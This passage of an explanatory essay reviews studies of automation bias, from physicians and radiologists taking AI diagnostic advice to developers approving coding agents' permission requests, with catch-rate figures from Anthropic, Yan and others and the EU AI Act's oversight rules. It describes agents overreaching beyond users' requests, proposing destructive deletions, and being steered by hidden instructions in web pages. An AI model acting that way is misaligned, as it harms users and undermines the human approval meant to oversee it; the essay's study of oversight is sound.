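Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself and somewhat better than physicians without advice, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. They followed the AI to some extent, choosing the exact treatment it named 26.8 percent of the time, against 8.0 percent without advice. But when the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid, and these plans were much more likely to be good than plans further away.

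The mammogram study may have turned out differently from the sepsis study because the decisions were of different kinds. A treatment recommendation can be partly right, and a physician can correct it by changing a dose, but a wrong diagnosis usually has less in it that she can keep. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which could have built up their trust, while the physicians in the sepsis study saw no such run.

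### Giving an answer before seeing the machine's

If seeing the machine's answer makes people less likely to find its mistakes, they could give their own answer first. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) used this order in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. One group diagnosed difficult kidney cases alone. The other gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise.

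Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2 percent of answers without AI and 57.5 percent with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 percent. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Ignoring good advice was a larger problem. When doctors were wrong at first and the AI was right, they corrected their answer less than half the time (85 of 178).

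The 1-in-69 figure probably overstates how well doctors resist bad advice. The 69 answers appear to include cases where the AI was also right and there was no bad advice to resist. Doctors could also list three diagnoses, so they could often add the AI's suggestion without removing their own. In the dermatology study, doctors also answered first but had to give a single answer, and wrong advice made them abandon a correct one in 17 of 48 cases.

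Doctors who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion may also put less work into that first answer, because they know they can revise it. In the AI group, doctors' first answers were right 25.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled. The gap could also be due to chance, or to differences in which cases people chose to complete. Neither this trial nor the dermatology study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order matters.

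### Explanations and citations

Another approach is to give people more information to help them judge the advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists matched |
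|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, perhaps because it made radiologists readier to accept correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it lets physicians identify the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so catching more mistakes doesn't seem to be the main reason they did better.

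The list of five diagnoses was meant to encourage radiologists to consider alternatives, but they matched its wrong first choice more than twice as often as they matched wrong answers in the other formats. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always on the same ones, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Seeing several options didn't protect the sepsis physicians either, as they moved towards the treatments on the AI's list to a similar extent whether the list was good or poor.

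Citations helped physicians when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked each physician whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right, physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent of the time if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong, physicians whose first answer was right kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none did.

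A physician who reads a source and finds that it seems to support the AI's answer has checked the answer, but the check has misled her. The source is not independent of the answer because the AI selected both. There were few cases, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with.

### Training, accountability and warnings about particular answers

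The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its output critically, but flawed recommendations still lowered their accuracy. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, but the result is consistent with Skitka's finding that training reduces commission errors without eliminating them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings, which are simpler than a course, on people who used a biased AI to classify tissue samples from invented patients. It reports that the warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

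People may also check more carefully if they feel responsible for the result. In the first flight experiment, students who thought they could off-load responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid for other reasons might have explained their reliance that way afterwards. Stronger evidence comes from the Berlin monitoring experiments, where people sharing a task with a partner missed fewer failures if they expected individual feedback.

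An AI recommendation can itself make some people feel accountable. One of the sepsis physicians wrote of the AI's advice, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision", and reported spending more time thinking about the patient as a result. Only seven participants said that the advice made them think harder, so this may not explain the group's results.

Warnings about particular answers tell people where to be careful, which general warnings don't. One trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such warnings. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating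 and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped because, unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, they varied with the recommendation.

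The rating is a second check by other models, and its value depends on whether they make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The researchers wrote the errors in this trial themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. If ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may also make it, and the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

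## Human approval of actions an AI system proposes

The doctors in those experiments used a machine's suggestion to reach their own decision, whereas an AI agent decides what to do next and asks a person only for permission.

### One approval request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program fails its tests. The agent reads some files, edits two of them, and then proposes deleting a folder. It shows her the command with the explanation "Remove old build files" and waits for her to approve or reject it. If the folder also holds the only copy of a colleague's data, approving the command destroys that data.

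Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* reports that Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) unless the user changed the settings.

When an AI agent asks a developer to approve deleting a folder, the request is a primed double-check because she sees the proposed answer before she has thought about which folders are safe to delete. The agent also writes the explanation, so if it has misunderstood what the folder contains, she reads the same mistake there, just as a second nurse reads the wrong label on a syringe.

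A person asked to approve an AI agent's action may have little evidence beyond the agent's own account of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners understood their agents mainly through outputs, changed files, logs and other things they could observe, including the agent's displayed reasoning. They were less sure what happened out of view. A log of changed files is fairly independent evidence, but it is available only after the agent has acted.

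The command can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command that starts a script looks routine whatever the script does. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

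### What the earlier findings predict

A person who reviews an AI system's approval requests all day will probably miss many of the harmful ones. Students in Skitka's flight simulation followed about two-thirds of their automated aid's wrong instructions, even though gauges on the same screen showed the correct readings. A developer reviewing an AI's request would have to leave the request and open the folder it refers to in order to find the mistake.

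A person who approves an AI system's actions will probably also catch a smaller share of harmful requests as harmless ones accumulate, though the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, students saw 240 circuit boards that a robot had marked correctly. When the robot then began to fail, they missed more defects than people working alone. But people who monitored a simulated chemical plant alone checked slightly more as the session went on.

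A second approver who can see that a colleague has already approved an action should reduce errors only slightly. Second checkers in the Berlin laboratory checked less when they saw a reliable partner's ratings, but these pairs still found more defects than one person did.

Approvers should do better if they have to work out the right action before they see the agent's proposal. This is the least certain prediction, because the nursing trials did not compare independent with primed double-checks, and blinding made only a marginal difference among Dutch radiologists.

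### Anthropic's figures

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company sees this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show how well someone reviews requests. If two of 1,000 requests are harmful and another 28 are harmless but unwanted, a perfect approver rejects those 30 and approves 97 percent. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97 percent, but has a 94 percent chance of approving both harmful ones. To tell these two approvers apart, we need to know which requests were harmful.

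Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do not agree to everything. They may read plans more carefully than commands. But developers also have opinions about the choices in a plan, and they may reject one just to ask for a different approach, so the 39 percent does not measure the share of errors that users catch either.

Anthropic measured a catch rate by planting an error, as researchers did in the simulated 2026 nursing trial. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

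The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 12 and 16 percent. That is far below the 35 percent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students handled correctly, and it fits the first prediction.

The catch rate also fell with repetition, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This fits the second prediction, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. To rule this out, the company would have to show that it randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command.

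Real users might do better or worse than the testers. The testers weren't risking their own files, so they had less reason to be careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command had nothing to do with their task. A harmful action that follows naturally from the agent's work could be harder to notice.

### The company's interest in the result

Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated reviewer would replace manual approval as the default for many Claude Code customers. In the experiment, that reviewer performed much better than people did. The company also reports that business customers who use the reviewer submit about 25 percent more code changes and can leave the agent working for longer. Longer runs increase use of the models the company sells.

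The company therefore gains if customers believe that their own approvals are nearly worthless. It also chose the commands, the testers and which measurements to publish, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment. The count of 143 could still be right, and the result is awkward for the company too, since manual approval was its own default safeguard until then. But the exact percentage is less trustworthy than the direction of the result.

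### An independent test with a much higher catch rate

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, a flight and some errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

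Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They also approved 94 percent of the necessary actions, so they were not blocking at random.

The result depended heavily on the action. Of these participants, 21 percent approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call was overreach by Yan's definition, though many people would welcome it. Excluding the call, the same participants blocked 68 percent of overreaching actions. Approving $12 travel insurance is also more defensible than approving a clearly dangerous command, which makes the gap between the two experiments more striking.

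One likely reason for the gap is that overreach made up 39 percent of the actions, so participants soon had reason to look for more. They also answered only 18 requests, each of which named the recipient, the data or the amount in plain language. Before starting, they considered how they would want an agent to handle spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which may have made them more alert. Yan did not vary these conditions separately, so we don't know which mattered.

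Yan's figures also show how much an approval rate depends on the share of requests that are overreach. Participants approved about 73 percent of the 18 actions. If only one action in 1,000 had been overreach, the same participants would have approved 94 percent while being just as careful.

### Fewer requests did not make people more careful

If approvers fail because they get too many requests, sending them fewer should help. Yan tested two ways to do this. In one group, an AI model let eight of the actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the other group, participants first set their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

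| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes some actions, and the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules apply, and the person decides the rest | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither group did better than people who answered every request, and the group with its own rules did worse by 20 percentage points after adjustment (interval 8 to 32). Some of that group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt protected by them. Cutting the number of requests by about 40 percent did not make people more careful, but each session had only 18 actions, so we can't tell from this what would happen to someone who went from 200 requests a day to 20.

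The rules are also a rough test of the prediction about working out the answer separately, because a person who chooses "never" decides before the agent has proposed anything. Participants instead chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. When they had decided in advance, their rules blocked 31 cases of overreach and allowed 15.

The share blocked went from one-third to two-thirds. But people who choose "never" are probably more cautious to begin with, and a blanket ban can also stop actions that the task needs. The result is a reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns some people to commit in advance.

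### Checking an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, checking code that an agent has already written. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests missed. The researchers had explained that these tests covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's sense of having checked properly is therefore unreliable, as it was for the Swiss nurses.

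The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. This is consistent with the Berlin finding that people check more carefully when they expect individual feedback. But the study had no group without feedback, so the rise may have come partly or wholly from practice.

Sometimes the agent's code failed the automatic tests, which made its mistake obvious. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When they did one task with correct code in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. A single success may have restored their trust, though the 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

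### What developers say about their own approvals

People who check code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code won't reveal every action, because an agent can delete data or read a password file and still produce correct code.

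In a survey, developers who knew about security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Awareness of a risk evidently isn't enough to make people check, although heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them completed suspiciously fast, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

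Other users stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users now watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which is closer to the pilot monitoring's job than to the second nurse's.

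### What a second approver would add

Anthropic and Yan each tested people who approved alone, so the prediction about a second approver remains untested, but their catch rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions. If one approver stops 13.6 percent of them, about 14 are stopped. If a second, fully independent approver stops 13.6 percent of the rest, the pair stops about 25 and lets about 75 through.

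The table repeats the sum for other catch rates and for high dependence, using the THERP equation.

| Catch rate of one approver | One approver stops | Two with high dependence stop | Two independent approvers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more requests) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action approved) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

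Two approvers who see the same command and the same explanation are unlikely to be independent, and seeing a colleague's approval makes an approver even less independent. But the main problem is the low catch rate of 13.6 percent. Even if approvers were fully independent, it would take 16 of them to stop nine of the ten actions.

Doubling one person's catch rate would reduce errors slightly more than adding a second person, and it may be easier to do. In White's experiment, chemotherapy nurses went from catching 15 percent of wrong-patient errors to catching 80 percent once their checklist named the two details to compare. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate close to the nurses' original 15 percent. A request to delete a folder could likewise include instructions to compare the folder's name with the task and to confirm that a backup exists. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' requests,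 and it would help only with mistakes that someone had foreseen.

Whether a second approver is worth the time depends on how rare harmful actions are and how much damage they would do. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request, so a second approver would need about 22 hours to answer 10,000 requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful (an invented figure), ten of those 10,000 are harmful. Even if she is fully independent, she would stop only about one more of the ten than the first approver would alone at the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, or about two more at the catch rate of Yan's participants. Stopping them would justify the 22 hours if they would have erased a company's database, but not if they would have erased temporary files.

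### Where the comparison with nurses and pilots fails

In Sydney, the second nurse spent more than six minutes on each double-check, nearly 50 times as long as Yan's participants spent on a request. An agent can send a developer more requests in an hour than a nurse gets in a shift. Approvers should therefore be more likely than nurses to act out of habit, and hospital data may overstate how well human approval works.

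The approver may also be less capable at the task than the agent she is checking. A second nurse usually has the same training as the first, but people use agents for tasks they could not do themselves. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice with agents does not seem to replace knowledge of the subject.

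An agent can attach a fluent justification to every request, whereas a nurse who asks for a check rarely argues for her dose. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. Wu and colleagues mention the risk that an agent may read a web page or document with hidden instructions that steer it towards something the user never wanted. The agent's explanation may then be misleading in a way that an honest nurse's mistake is not.

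In other ways, the approver is better placed than a second nurse or pilot. She need not worry about embarrassing the agent or questioning its seniority, concerns that kept some junior nurses and first officers quiet. The agent also has no obvious reason to work less carefully because someone will check its actions, so the social loafing that can affect the first person in a double-check should not arise. However, the agent's user might give it riskier work because the approval step is there.

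Computers also make approvals easy to record and test. Hospitals seldom know which errors two nurses both missed, but a company could occasionally show its developers a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, and tell each developer whether they had caught it. This would measure how often developers catch dangerous requests during real work, give them the individual feedback that improved checking in Berlin, and let them see such requests more often.

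Many of an agent's actions can be undone, unlike giving a child an overdose of morphine. If a computer keeps copies of deleted files, a person who wrongly approves a deletion can restore the files in a few minutes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions can be reversed.

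Approvers could then concentrate on actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email or publishing a password, as ISMP wants nurses to concentrate on high-alert drugs. This would save time and limit the damage from missed errors, but Yan's results suggest that people might not read the remaining requests any more carefully.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much.

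Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much on its own, since Skitka's students still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions after a lesson on it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, reach a similar conclusion from case studies of cars, airliners and missile defence, and argue that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. They recommend qualification standards for users and interfaces designed around people's limits.

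The law requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Paragraph 5, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The law's introductory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

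"Separately" suggests an independent double-check, but it leaves unclear whether the second person may know the first person's verdict. Even if neither knows the other's verdict, both start from the match the software proposed. The software's wrong matches will often be between people who look alike, and a strong resemblance can mislead both checkers. The second person should still catch some errors, but fewer than if the two checkers' errors were independent.

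These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a July 2026 amendment set a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028. The two-person rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a police force could lawfully act on a match that only one person has checked.
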